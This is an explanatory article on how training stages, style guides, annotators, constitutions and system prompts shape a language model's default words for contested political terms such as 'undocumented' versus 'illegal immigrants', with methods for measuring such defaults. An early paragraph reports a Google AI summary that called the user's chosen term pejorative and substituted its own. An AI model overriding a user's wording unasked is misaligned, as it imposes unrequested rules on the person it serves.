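# Where a Language Model's Default Words for Contested Political Subjects Come From

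## Contested words, defaults, and how a model is trained

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and such models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. When a model writes about politics, it has to name people and policies, some of which have no name that every side accepts. For example, a user might ask which students can pay the lower in-state tuition at American state colleges. The question doesn't supply a term for students who lack legal immigration status, but a full answer needs one, because states differ in how they treat these students. The model could write "undocumented students", "illegal immigrants" or "unauthorized immigrants", or use a longer description such as "students living in the country without legal permission". It could also give both "undocumented" and "illegal" and explain that people argue over these terms.

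In *Words Matter*, an essay for an ethics center at Santa Clara University, Kwan reviews the objections to each of the short labels for immigrants without legal status. Conservatives tend to prefer "illegal immigrant" because it emphasizes that a law was broken. Critics reply that it suggests a crime where there may be none, since overstaying a visa is a civil offense. Liberals often prefer "undocumented immigrant", which many conservatives consider a euphemism that suggests a mere paperwork problem. It is also inexact, because a person without legal status may have many documents, such as a New York City identity card. Kwan leans toward "unauthorized" but concedes that it isn't neutral either, because an authority may be whoever has the power to decide or whoever has the right to.

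A *contested term pair* is two names for roughly the same thing, each associated with one side of a political dispute, such as "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal immigrant". A model's *default word choice* is the term it uses when neither the user nor the operator (the business that has built a product on the model) has signalled a preference. Some complaints in the press are therefore not about defaults. A writer for The Federalist (2025), a conservative opinion site, described searching Google for "texas scholarships for illegal aliens". The AI summary above the results called "illegal alien" pejorative and recommended "undocumented students" or "immigrant students", overriding the preference the user had signalled. One writer's search is thin evidence, but it does suggest a leaning strong enough to persist when the user's wording goes against it.

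*Stance* is the position a model takes on a policy question, as distinct from the words it uses. A model can use one side's word and argue the other side's case. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to persuade survey participants that "illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition at state colleges", which uses the conservative noun to argue for the liberal policy. People who talked with the chatbot ended up 0.36 points above a placebo group on a five-point scale of support for such policies. The study did not vary the noun, so it cannot show whether the liberal noun would have worked better. Politicians also use the other side's words. Mother Jones' *Anti-Immigrant Language Is Rising* notes that Andrew Cuomo said "illegal immigrant" in a debate among Democratic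 candidates for mayor of New York.

The distinction between stance and wording matters because much of the research on the politics of language models measures stance. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) treats the two separately, using a standard political questionnaire for stance and another analysis for framing and for how positive or negative the wording is. But that second analysis does not count which rival name a model picks. A finding that a model leans left on policy is only weak evidence of which names it uses.

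### Whether the words are interchangeable

The default would matter little if readers reacted the same way to both names. *What do Americans think about immigrants?* (Rossell Hayes, 2025) describes an experiment on this by the polling company YouGov. In December 2023 and January 2024, YouGov randomly divided 3,000 adult U.S. citizens into six groups of about 500. Each group saw one of three wordings: "immigrants", "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented immigrants". Three of the groups said directly whether they had a favorable or unfavorable opinion of the people named. The other three took part in a list experiment, a method for measuring opinions that people might not give candidly when asked directly. They saw the phrase in a list with liberals, moderates, conservatives, atheists and Evangelical Christians, and said only how many of the six they viewed favorably. The lists differed only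 in the wording for immigrants, so any difference in the average counts should reflect that wording.

| Wording | Favorable | Unfavorable | Neither | Average number of groups viewed favorably (list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 20% | 22% | 57% | 2.53 |
| Illegal immigrants | 20% | 38% | 42% | 2.25 |
| Undocumented immigrants | 13% | 39% | 48% | 2.27 |

When asked directly, people disliked the two groups equally. But fewer people viewed "undocumented" immigrants favorably than "illegal" ones, the opposite of what campaigners against the word "illegal" would expect. The gap was widest among independents, 21% of whom viewed "illegal" immigrants favorably, compared with 6% for "undocumented" immigrants. Rossell Hayes suggests that some people may give no opinion because they don't know the word "undocumented" well, and that others who sympathize with the immigrants may react against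 "illegal" by answering more warmly than they otherwise would. With a margin of error of about 6.5 points for each group, a seven-point gap is at the edge of what the survey could detect.

In the list experiment the gap nearly vanished, with averages of 2.27 and 2.25, a difference of two percentage points. YouGov takes this as a sign that the label changes what people are willing to say but not their opinions. That reading is plausible, but the data are only weak evidence for it. The answers tabulated in YouGov's *Opinions of Immigrants* have a standard deviation of about 1.3 groups, and with some 490 people per list, the uncertainty in the difference is at least 16 points either way. The result is as consistent with a true gap of seven points as with no gap.

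The evidence still supports the modest claim that the two names draw different answers to an otherwise identical question. *An Experimental Assessment of the Public's Views on Immigration* (Chenane, Pryce and Lee, 2024) also used YouGov data and found different reactions to the two terms.

A developer who follows majority usage also chooses a side. In a January poll (Napolitan News Service, 2026), 55% of voters picked "illegal immigrant" for someone who crosses the border without registering with officials, and 24% picked "undocumented migrant". The question left out people who overstay visas, for whom "illegal" is more disputable. Still, a model that says "undocumented" by default differs from most voters' choice, so the explanation must lie somewhere in how developers make models.

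### The stages of training

Most companies describe their training only in outline. The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, so the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a good guide to what the stages contain.

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers collect writing, split it into tokens (words or parts of words) and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts each token from the ones before it. The result is a *base model*, which continues text and is not yet an assistant. The Olmo 3 corpus contained 5.93 trillion tokens, with 76.1% from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. A model can learn a word preference simply from how often words appear. If sentences that open with "millions of" continue more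 often with "undocumented immigrants" than with "illegal immigrants", the model learns to give the first continuation a higher probability.

Developers choose the filters that select training text from the web, not the individual sentences. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion after removing spam, pages in other languages and duplicates. A small program, trained on collections that include chatbot conversations, then scored every page for quality, and the team repeated the best pages up to seven times. If pages that resemble a chatbot's answers also tend to use "undocumented", the filter would raise that word's share of the corpus even though no one had immigration in mind.

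There is some evidence that the training corpus influences a model's politics in general. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that models' political stances correlate strongly with those in their training data, and that this was already true of most base models. They did not measure the use of contested terms.

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant does not cleanly separate the influence of the web from the influence of tuning, because a modern base model has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style prose. Late in training its base model, for example, the Olmo team added another 100 billion tokens of selected material, which included questions and answers written by other models, as well as examples of following instructions.

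*Supervised fine-tuning* is further training on example answers to prompts, and whoever writes the answers chooses the words. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) described fine-tuning data that the company made with human reviewers, who followed written guidelines such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". A reviewer could fully follow that guideline, which governs stance, and still let one side's term through because it seemed like the ordinary word.

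In newer training recipes, other models write much of the fine-tuning data. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set has 2.15 million prompts, and the team replaced answers from older OpenAI models with answers from GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 tends to use "undocumented", Olmo can learn to do the same from those answers. The prompt collections cover mathematics, coding, science and safety, with no separate category for politics, so political wording is mostly a by-product of general chat.

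*Preference training* then makes better-rated answers more likely. Usually someone, such as an *annotator* (a person paid to write or rate answers), compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some developers first train a *reward model* on the ratings and use it to score further answers, but Olmo's method trains on the pairs directly. For many of its 259,922 preference prompts, the Olmo team didn't compare the answers. It took the preferred answer from a large model in the Chinese Qwen3 family and the rejected one from a very small model in the same family, assuming that the larger model writes better. For others, it used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

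A model trained on preference pairs learns whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, including differences its developers didn't intend. Ettinger and colleagues found that this happened with length. Large models write longer answers and AI judges tend to rate them higher, so models trained on such pairs became long-winded, and the team had to drop chat pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. The same could happen with word choice. If the large Qwen model uses "undocumented" more often than the small one, training favors the word even though no person has judged it.

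Companies with commercial assistants still employ people for part of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. It also says that training after pretraining aimed to bring the models' behavior in line with Claude's *constitution*, a document in which the developer's staff describe how its model should behave. That document could set a word preference through an explicit rule about terminology, or through a general call for neutral language that annotators and AI judges must then interpret.

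The developer or the operator writes the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions placed before each conversation. It involves no training. An instruction such as "use neutral terms" may shift the model's default words. The nouns in the prompt may also shift them, because the model continues from all the text it is given.

### What it means for a default to come from a source

A model's default words for contested political subjects may come from four sources: pretraining text, the style guides of newsrooms and governments, annotators and their instructions, and constitutions, whose counterpart at the time of use is the system prompt. Style guides mostly affect a model through the other three. In 2013, for example, the Associated Press told journalists to stop calling people "illegal", which changed the wording of newspaper articles that later became pretraining text. The same rule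 can also reach a model through an annotator who has absorbed newspaper usage, or through a constitution whose drafters borrowed it. When the annotator is itself a language model, its own pretraining influences its judgments.

The contributions of different sources therefore need not add up to 100 percent. "How much of the default comes from X" has a definite meaning if it refers to how far the default would move if someone changed only X. That movement can be measured as a change in the share of answers that use a term or in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one term's probability to its rival's.

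In an invented case, a model writes "undocumented" in 90 of 100 neutral answers. Its developer retrains it on a corpus where that word and the competing term are equally common, keeps every later stage the same, and finds that the model now uses the word in 60. Pretraining text therefore accounts for 30 points of the default when compared with a balanced corpus. The figure would probably be larger if the comparison were a corpus of conservative talk radio. The share attributed to any cause always depends on what replaces it.

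Suppose a constitution also prescribes "undocumented", and either that rule or the original corpus is enough to produce the word by itself. Balancing the corpus then doesn't change the default, because the rule still produces it. Deleting only the rule doesn't change it either, because the original corpus is still there. Each source therefore gets a share of zero when it is changed alone, even though the two together explain the whole default.

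For style guides, "nothing else" has to be read more loosely, because changing a style guide would have almost no effect if the articles, the annotators and the constitution all stayed the same. The sensible question is what newspapers would have printed under a different rule, and what a model trained on those newspapers would output.

Some of these changes are easy to make. Anthropic tests its models for political even-handedness on 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides, once with no system prompt and once with the prompt from its consumer app, which includes an instruction to be even-handed. Comparing the two runs comes close to changing only one source, though the test measures how well a model engages with each side, not which nouns it uses. The card also compares Mythos 5.1, which scored 98.3% without a system prompt, with its predecessor Mythos 5, which scored 94.9%. That difference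 can't be attributed to any one source, because two generations of a model differ in many ways.

The effects of pretraining are much harder to test than those of a system prompt, where anyone can delete a line and ask again the same afternoon. The larger Olmo 3 model spent about 47 days in its pretraining stages, on as many as 1,024 processors, and the team put the cost of the full run at $2.75 million. Hardly anyone can rebuild a corpus to see what happens to one noun, so most estimates of the corpus's contribution have to be indirect.

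## How a default word choice is measured

To estimate what the corpus contributes, even indirectly, researchers need to quantify the default itself. They can use the probabilities a model assigns to competing terms, the terms it uses in free answers, or how closely its vocabulary resembles one party's speech. These measures can give conflicting results, and all of them vary with the wording of the question.

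### The log-odds of a term pair

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A researcher can therefore stop a sentence just before the contested term, as in "The new law will affect thousands of", and read off the probabilities of the two rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "undocumented" 0.30 and "illegal" 0.10. The odds are 3 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

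log-odds = ln(0.30 / 0.10) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

Equal probabilities give log-odds of zero, and swapping the two probabilities gives −1.1. Log-odds also show shifts that a few sampled answers would miss. If retraining moved the probabilities to 0.28 and 0.12, the log-odds would fall to about 0.85. But log-odds don't show how often either term appears. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 also has log-odds of 1.1, though it almost always writes something else at that point. The sum of the two probabilities should therefore be reported with the log-odds.

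Many words consist of several tokens, which complicates the arithmetic. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) sets out the basic rule, which is to multiply the probabilities of a word's tokens, each one given everything before it. Suppose the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) keeps "illegal" whole but splits "undocumented" into "un" and "documented". If "un" has a probability of 0.50 and "documented" follows it with a probability of 0.60, the product is 0.30, as before. Comparing only the first tokens would give 0.50 against 0.10 and log-odds of 1.6, which overstates the preference for "undocumented" because "un" can also begin "unauthorized" or "unemployed".

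A subtler error can occur at the end of a word. In the GPT family and many other models, a token's leading space marks where a word begins, but nothing marks where it ends. If a tokenizer builds "illegally" from "illegal" and "ly", the probability of the token "illegal" includes some cases of "illegally". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that word probabilities can add up to more than 1 if they are computed without accounting for this. Pimentel and Meister's correction multiplies the product of the token probabilities by the probability that the word ends there, then divides by the probability that a new word begins where this one does. The divisor is the same for two words competing for the same slot, so it cancels in the log-odds, but the multiplier doesn't. If 0.02 of the 0.10 comes from "illegally", the corrected log-odds are 1.3.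 When Pimentel and Meister applied the correction to two earlier linguistic analyses, the measured quantities changed significantly but the conclusions held.

Most contested terms are phrases, so their later words also affect the measurement. If "immigrants" follows "undocumented" with a probability of 0.60 and "illegal" with a probability of 0.45, the full terms have probabilities of 0.18 and 0.045, and the log-odds rise to 1.4. The probability falls more for "illegal immigrants" because "illegal" has other common continuations, including "aliens". If "illegal aliens" has a probability of 0.03 and a researcher counts it on the same side as "illegal immigrants", the log-odds are 0.9. The researcher has to decide on non-mathematical grounds whether to group the two terms, and that decision matters more here than the correction for word endings.

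A test that looks only at the first token after "thousands of" can't distinguish "immigrants in the country illegally" from plain "immigrants", because the disputed word comes after the noun. One alternative is to write out the whole sentence with each term and multiply the probabilities of all its tokens. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2024) does this for words in the middle of a sentence. The method has the advantage of counting the words after the term, but longer names tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1.

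Log-odds also require access to token probabilities, which developers can withhold. OpenAI withdrew this access for the GPT models that Watson and colleagues were testing, so the team had results for 12 sets of words on those models instead of 52.

### Counting terms in free answers

The alternative is to ask a neutral question many times and sort the answers by the terms they contain. This comes closer to what users see and works on any model. The sorting needs at least four categories: one term only, the rival only, both, and neither.

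Another invented example shows why the measure has to include answers that use neither term. Of 100 answers about in-state tuition, 45 use only "undocumented", 15 use only "illegal", 10 use both and 30 use neither. An operator then adds an instruction to use neutral language, and the counts become 6, 2, 2 and 90. The ratio of the two terms is still 3 to 1, so the log-odds are still 1.1, even though most answers used at least one of the terms before the instruction and most use neither after it. The second ratio is also weak evidence of a preference, because a model with no preference would split eight answers at least that unevenly 29% of the time.

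The "neither" category also covers different behaviors. One answer may say "students without legal status", while another may discuss tuition without mentioning immigrants. A careful count separates them, because the first would presumably result from an instruction in a constitution to use neutral terms, and the second from a model's avoidance of the subject.

The *both* category matters for a similar reason. *Same question, different history* (2026) counts names in free answers about disputed inventions. This is a close parallel, though it concerns credit rather than political terms. On who invented radio, Marconi appeared in 100% of answers in Italian and 98% in other languages, while Tesla appeared in 72% of answers in English and 71% in other languages. Many answers must have named both men, and a scheme that assigned each answer to only one of them would not have recorded that.

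A program that only searches for strings will also miscount, because an answer may quote a term to reject it or cite a title that contains it, such as the Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996. Writers also tend to repeat a term once they have settled on it, so it makes more sense to count the answers that use a term than the number of times it appears.

### Similarity to partisan speech

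Log-odds and counts both start from a list of term pairs, and whoever writes the list can tilt the result. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) took the list for their newspaper study, *What Drives Media Slant?*, from politicians. They counted two- and three-word phrases by speaker and party in the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates in Congress. Before counting, they removed very common words and reduced the rest to their roots, so that "tax cut" and "tax cuts" counted as one phrase. They then kept the phrases that one party used much more than the other. There were 1,000 of these *partisan phrases*, according to *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?*, a summary from NBER, the economic research organization that circulated an early version of the paper.

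Pearson's chi-squared statistic ranks the phrases. Let R and D be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used a phrase, and r and d the number of times they used any other phrase. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking,

χ² = (R·d − D·r)² / [(R + D)(R + r)(D + d)(r + d)]

This measure is zero when a phrase makes up the same share of each party's speech. It is high only when the phrase is reasonably common and makes up a much larger share of one party's speech than of the other's.

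One of Gentzkow and Shapiro's examples, "death tax" and "estate tax", is a true contested term pair. Conservative opponents of the federal tax on inheritances coined "death tax". In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The log-odds of "death tax" over "estate tax" were therefore about 2.1 for Republicans and −1.7 for Democrats.

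The two economists then counted the articles containing each phrase on the list in 433 daily newspapers and placed each paper according to whether its usage was more like a Republican's or a Democrat's. They excluded Associated Press stories and, where they could, opinion pieces. They wrote that the index compares newspapers to one another, "not to a benchmark of 'true' or 'unbiased' reporting".

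Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, applied the method to language models, with 1,000 two-word phrases for each party from congressional remarks between 2010 and 2022. The models wrote policy recommendations on 27 topics and commentary on 290 public figures. Rozado then compared their phrase frequencies with each party's, using the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q, let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. Then

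JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)]

where the sums run over all the phrases x. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no phrase in common.

Rozado's score is a model's divergence from the Democrats' language minus its divergence from the Republicans', so a negative score means that the model's language is closer to the Democrats'. For example, of the two names for the inheritance tax, Democrats in 2005 used "estate tax" 85% of the time and Republicans 11%. A hypothetical model that writes "estate tax" 90% of the time would diverge by about 0.004 from the Democrats and 0.51 from the Republicans, for a score of about −0.51 on these two names alone. The public chat models in the study all had negative scores.

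As a check, Rozado scored a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the scores correlated at 0.80 with the bias ratings of AllSides, a company that classifies outlets from left to right. This is good evidence that the method can rank texts by their political leaning. Its greatest weakness is that a score of zero may not be neutral, because one party's phrases may be more common in everyday English. Rozado's list has "health insurance" and "domestic violence" on the Democratic side and "fiscal year" and "marine corps" on the Republican side. If ordinary people use the Democratic phrases more often, a model that copied ordinary English perfectly would score as Democratic. Rozado raises this possibility but calls it speculative, because there is no agreed record of everyday language to compare with.

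The phrases also reflect what a text is about. Gentzkow and Shapiro dropped the Chicago Defender, a historically Black newspaper, because it scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that came from the phrase "African American", which strongly predicted liberal views in Congress. Similarly, "gun violence" and "balanced budget" name different subjects, so a model that discusses guns more than deficits will score as Democratic whatever terms it uses for them. A partisan-phrase score is therefore only weak evidence about any particular term pair. Restricting the list to real pairs like "death tax" and "estate tax" would solve this, but someone would again have to choose the pairs.

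### How the user's words change the answer

A user who writes "illegal immigrants" has already signalled a preference, so the reply no longer shows the model's default wording. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of what such signals do, measures how the user's words change a model's stance, not which words the model uses in its reply.

The team tested seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and three closed models that run only on their developers' services: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The questions covered ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, though not every topic in every country. The team prepared two versions of each question with opposing vocabulary, using term pairs that a language model proposed and the team reviewed. One question was whether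 the UK should give military assistance "to the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion" or, in the other version, "to the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation".

The models answered each version five times on a five-point scale of agreement and five times in free text of up to 50 words. Three of the seven open-weight models also scored the stance of each text, without information about which version had prompted it or which model had written it, and the team took the median score. Averaged over all ten models and both formats, the stance differed by 0.74 points between the two vocabularies, shifting toward the side whose words the question used. Every model shifted in that direction in both formats.

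In some pairs the model changed sides, meaning that its two answers fell on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint:

| Models | Agreement scale | Free text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Individual models differ widely from these averages. GPT-6 Luna reversed its stance in 20.9% of pairs on the agreement scale, while neither of the other closed models exceeded 0.9%. The free-text figure for open-weight models also ranges from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on which single judge is used in place of the median. The evidence that vocabulary shifts stance is strong, but the rate of reversal is much less certain.

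The share of the shift that comes from partisan coloring is also debatable. "Unprovoked invasion" includes a factual claim that "special military operation" omits, so a person might reasonably answer the two questions differently. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that their pairs are not strictly equivalent and treat the difference in meaning as part of the signal. Immigration showed the smallest effect of the ten topics, 0.28 points, compared with 1.10 for Gaza, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of swapping "undocumented" for "illegal".

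The paper also doesn't identify what causes the sensitivity to terms. It suggests that political associations in the training data could explain it, but says that finding out would require comparing successive versions of one model during training, or a base model with its tuned counterpart.

Besides vocabulary, information about the user can affect a model's answers. When the team put a short biography before a neutral survey question, calling the user liberal instead of conservative moved the average answer by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might infer the user's politics from them, so an ordinary personal account is a poor place to test a default.

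### Asking a model about its words

Asking a model for the correct term is a different test from measuring which term it uses by default, as Watson and colleagues' experiments show. The models they tested date from 2020 to 2024, so the results do not describe current assistants, but unlike most work in this area, the study measures word choice itself. It covers nouns such as "congressperson", "congresswoman" and "congressman", and "they" as a pronoun for one person. For each sentence, the team divided the probability of the gender-neutral form by the total for all the forms. If the neutral form has a probability of 0.30 and the only alternative has 0.10, the result is 0.75, equivalent to log-odds of 1.1.

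In one experiment, Watson and colleagues asked nine models for the best word to complete a sentence, after a line such as "Assume you want to use language that is correct". Other versions asked for "natural" language, for language that sounded progressive or conservative, or for language in line with associated values, such as being inclusive or respecting tradition. In almost all cases, the results for correct or natural language were closest to those for conservative values. When compared with results for the bare labels "progressive" and "conservative", pronouns showed the same pattern, but nouns gave mixed results. The team suggests that this is because neutral nouns are better established, and so seem correct whatever a speaker's politics. Two models were left out of the pronoun analysis because they didn't reliably use "they" more when asked to sound progressive or inclusive.

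A further experiment varied how explicitly the prompt mentioned word choice. In the GPT and Llama models, more explicit prompts generally increased the use of gender-neutral forms. For nouns, just listing the three options beforehand had a positive estimated effect on the use of these forms in all nine models. However, asking for the word to "refer to" a person, instead of the word to "complete" the sentence, reduced the use of singular "they", and Google's three Flan-T5 models followed no clear pattern.

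A model can favor one term when someone asks about word choice and another when it writes about the subject. A journalist who asks a chatbot whether "illegal immigrant" is acceptable learns what rule it gives, but the chatbot may not follow that rule when it answers a question about tuition.

### Place names and other languages

Place names make it even harder to ask a neutral question. The islets that South Korea calls Dokdo are Takeshima in Japan, and the islands that Japan calls Senkaku are Diaoyu in China. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tests four small models on both disputes. The models were built mainly for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English speakers. A question in English can give both names or describe the place by its location, but "Dokdo" is the ordinary word in Korean, so the language of the question largely determines which term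 it uses.

A model's stance also varies with the language of the prompt. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) scores models on disputes between the United States and China, presenting each item in English and Chinese and in opposed framings. On China's claims in the South China Sea, all eleven models scored lower in Chinese than in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.27 in English and 0.05 in Chinese, and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored −0.38 in English and −2.0 in Chinese.

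In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of language from the effect of the model. They had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where each neutral passage fell between the same model's arguments for the two sides. The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where neutral passages fell, and the choice of model for 12%. But systematic variation was a small share of the total, because about 88% of all the variation arose among prompts with the same topic, language and model. That variation persisted when the team turned off random sampling, so it came from the wording of the prompts.

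This measures position, and none of these multilingual studies establishes how often a model picks one rival name over another. If position varies that much with phrasing, the choice of nouns may be no steadier. Amayuelas and colleagues also used a single translation of their prompts, so some of the apparent effect of language may come from how particular phrases were translated.

Country and date can change the default too. After an executive order by President Trump, Google said in January 2025 that it would change "Gulf of Mexico" to "Gulf of America" on its U.S. maps (Fortune, 2025). A model trained mostly on text from before the order would be unlikely to use the new name, whatever its political slant. Anyone testing this pair of names has to state when the developer collected the training text and where the supposed user lives.

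### What a sound test holds fixed

A question that tests a model's default wording should not include either of the competing terms or mention wording or the user's politics. "Who can pay in-state tuition in Texas?" meets this standard. "What do states offer people living here without legal permission?" is less safe, because the model may copy that description and inflate the count of answers that use neither term. The system prompt should be checked too, since a contested term there can affect the model's wording just as one in the user's question can.

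To change only one source, a researcher has to hold constant the questions, the language, the user's country, the system prompt, any documents the model can search, and the sampling settings. Each version of the model should get the same set of questions, phrased in many different ways, because repeating one question would mostly measure how the model responds to that question. With two hundred answers per version, each to a different phrasing, the difference between two versions in the share of answers that use a given term would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

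Comparing a base model with a tuned one is harder, because a base model may not answer a question. Researchers can give both models the same half-written answer, stopping just before the contested term, and compare the log-odds at that point. But the tuned model normally works inside a chat format that the base model may never have seen, so researchers should run the test with and without that format. Otherwise, the effect of a change in the prompt could be mistaken for an effect of training.

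## Political vocabulary in pretraining data

For each token it predicts in pretraining, a model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Suppose that a certain kind of sentence continues with "undocumented" a fraction p of the time and with "illegal" the rest of the time, and that the model gives these words probabilities of q and 1 − q. The average penalty is then

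−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q equals p. A model that learns well therefore reproduces the proportions in its training text.

What counts is the proportions in similar contexts, which can differ greatly from the totals for the whole corpus. In this invented corpus, "illegal" is more than twice as common as "undocumented" overall but much rarer in explanatory articles:

| Kind of text | "undocumented" | "illegal" | Log-odds of "undocumented" |
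|---|---|---|---|
| Comment threads | 200 | 800 | −1.4 |
| Explanatory articles | 150 | 50 | 1.1 |
| Whole corpus | 350 | 850 | −0.9 |

A question about who can pay in-state tuition calls for an explanation, so a model trained on this corpus would use "undocumented" about three times out of four. Real prompts are usually more ambiguous. If the context looks 70% like an explanatory article and 30% like a comment thread, the probability of "undocumented" is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.585, and the log-odds fall to 0.3. If the resemblance to an article is below about 55%, "illegal" becomes the default. Another thousand comments with the same mix of terms would make "illegal" even more common overall, but would barely change the answer to a prompt that clearly calls for an explanation.

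Tuning could therefore also change a model's default nouns without any examples about immigration, because an assistant that has learned to explain things in an even tone writes more like the articles than the comments.

General research on word prediction supports this emphasis on context. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 snapshots of models at different points in training. Three quantities accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models' word predictions: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. As training continued, the predictions reflected longer runs of preceding words. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) reports that the link between a word's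 overall frequency and a small model's predictions was strongest after only 128 training updates and then weakened. The link was also weaker in larger models. Neither study looked at political terms, but the mechanism is not specific to any subject.

### The political lean of whole corpora

The most thorough survey of politics in training data, by Ceron and colleagues, covers six datasets behind three open models: Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. The team randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the main Olmo corpus, and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They excluded code and mathematics collections and non-English text. Two language models then labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

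| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

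The data for the later stages contain less politics, but the politics they do contain is more one-sided.

These ratios are only as reliable as the classifier's labels. On 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. On 145 partisan documents from Olmo's pretraining text, it found 89% and 81%. A more serious concern is that it may label neutral pages as partisan, as it did with 14% of the neutral news articles. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, since it labeled only 6% of Dolma 3 as partisan in total. But even a 2% error rate on neutral pages would account for almost a third of that 6%, and the 145 documents included no neutral ones, so they can't be used to measure this error.

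The labels also depend partly on vocabulary. The classifier's prompt lists "death tax" and "pro-life" as signs of a right-leaning text, and "estate tax" and "pro-choice" as signs of a left-leaning one. "Estate tax" is the ordinary name of the tax, so a dry article about inheritance could be rated further left for using it. The ratios therefore mix stance, subject and wording, and can't show how often any one term occurs.

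As a separate check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 popular American news sites. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the matched documents, depending on the corpus, but 74 of the 94 sites (79%) were classified as left-leaning. This suggests that the corpora roughly mirror the list of popular news sites, and that the lean existed before any developer collected the text.

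### From the data to the model

To compare the data with the models, the team took 239 policy statements from voting-advice applications in seven European countries and collected 2,160 answers to each, using many wordings. The answers gave every model a score from −1 to 1 on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration. GPT-5.4 mini judged which documents supported or opposed each policy, and a dataset's score was

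(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

The base version of Olmo 3 correlated at 0.92 with Dolma 3 and 0.91 with Dolmino 3. The model correlated at 0.96 with the fine-tuning data after supervised fine-tuning, and at 0.93 with the preference data after preference training. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon2 and 0.66 for Pythia, whose result was not statistically significant because the model gave many invalid answers. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the model already matches the data after pretraining, since fine-tuning raised the correlation only a little. However, Olmo's late pretraining data includes assistant-style text, so the match did not necessarily come from web text alone.

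Each correlation is based on only eight points, and the coding of the issues partly explains why it is high. Supporting the policy is the left-leaning answer on four issues and the right-leaning answer on the other four. A dataset or model that leans left on every issue therefore has positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest. The scores of such a dataset and such a model could correlate strongly even if their sizes were unrelated.

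The pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. That makes it hard to tell whether a model resembles its own corpus in particular or English-language web text in general. Falcon2 correlates at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, which correlates at 0.956 with Dolma 3. If both figures hold for the same eight issues, Falcon2 must also correlate at 0.70 or more with Dolma 3, a corpus built for a different model. The team stresses that its correlations don't show that changing the data would change the model.

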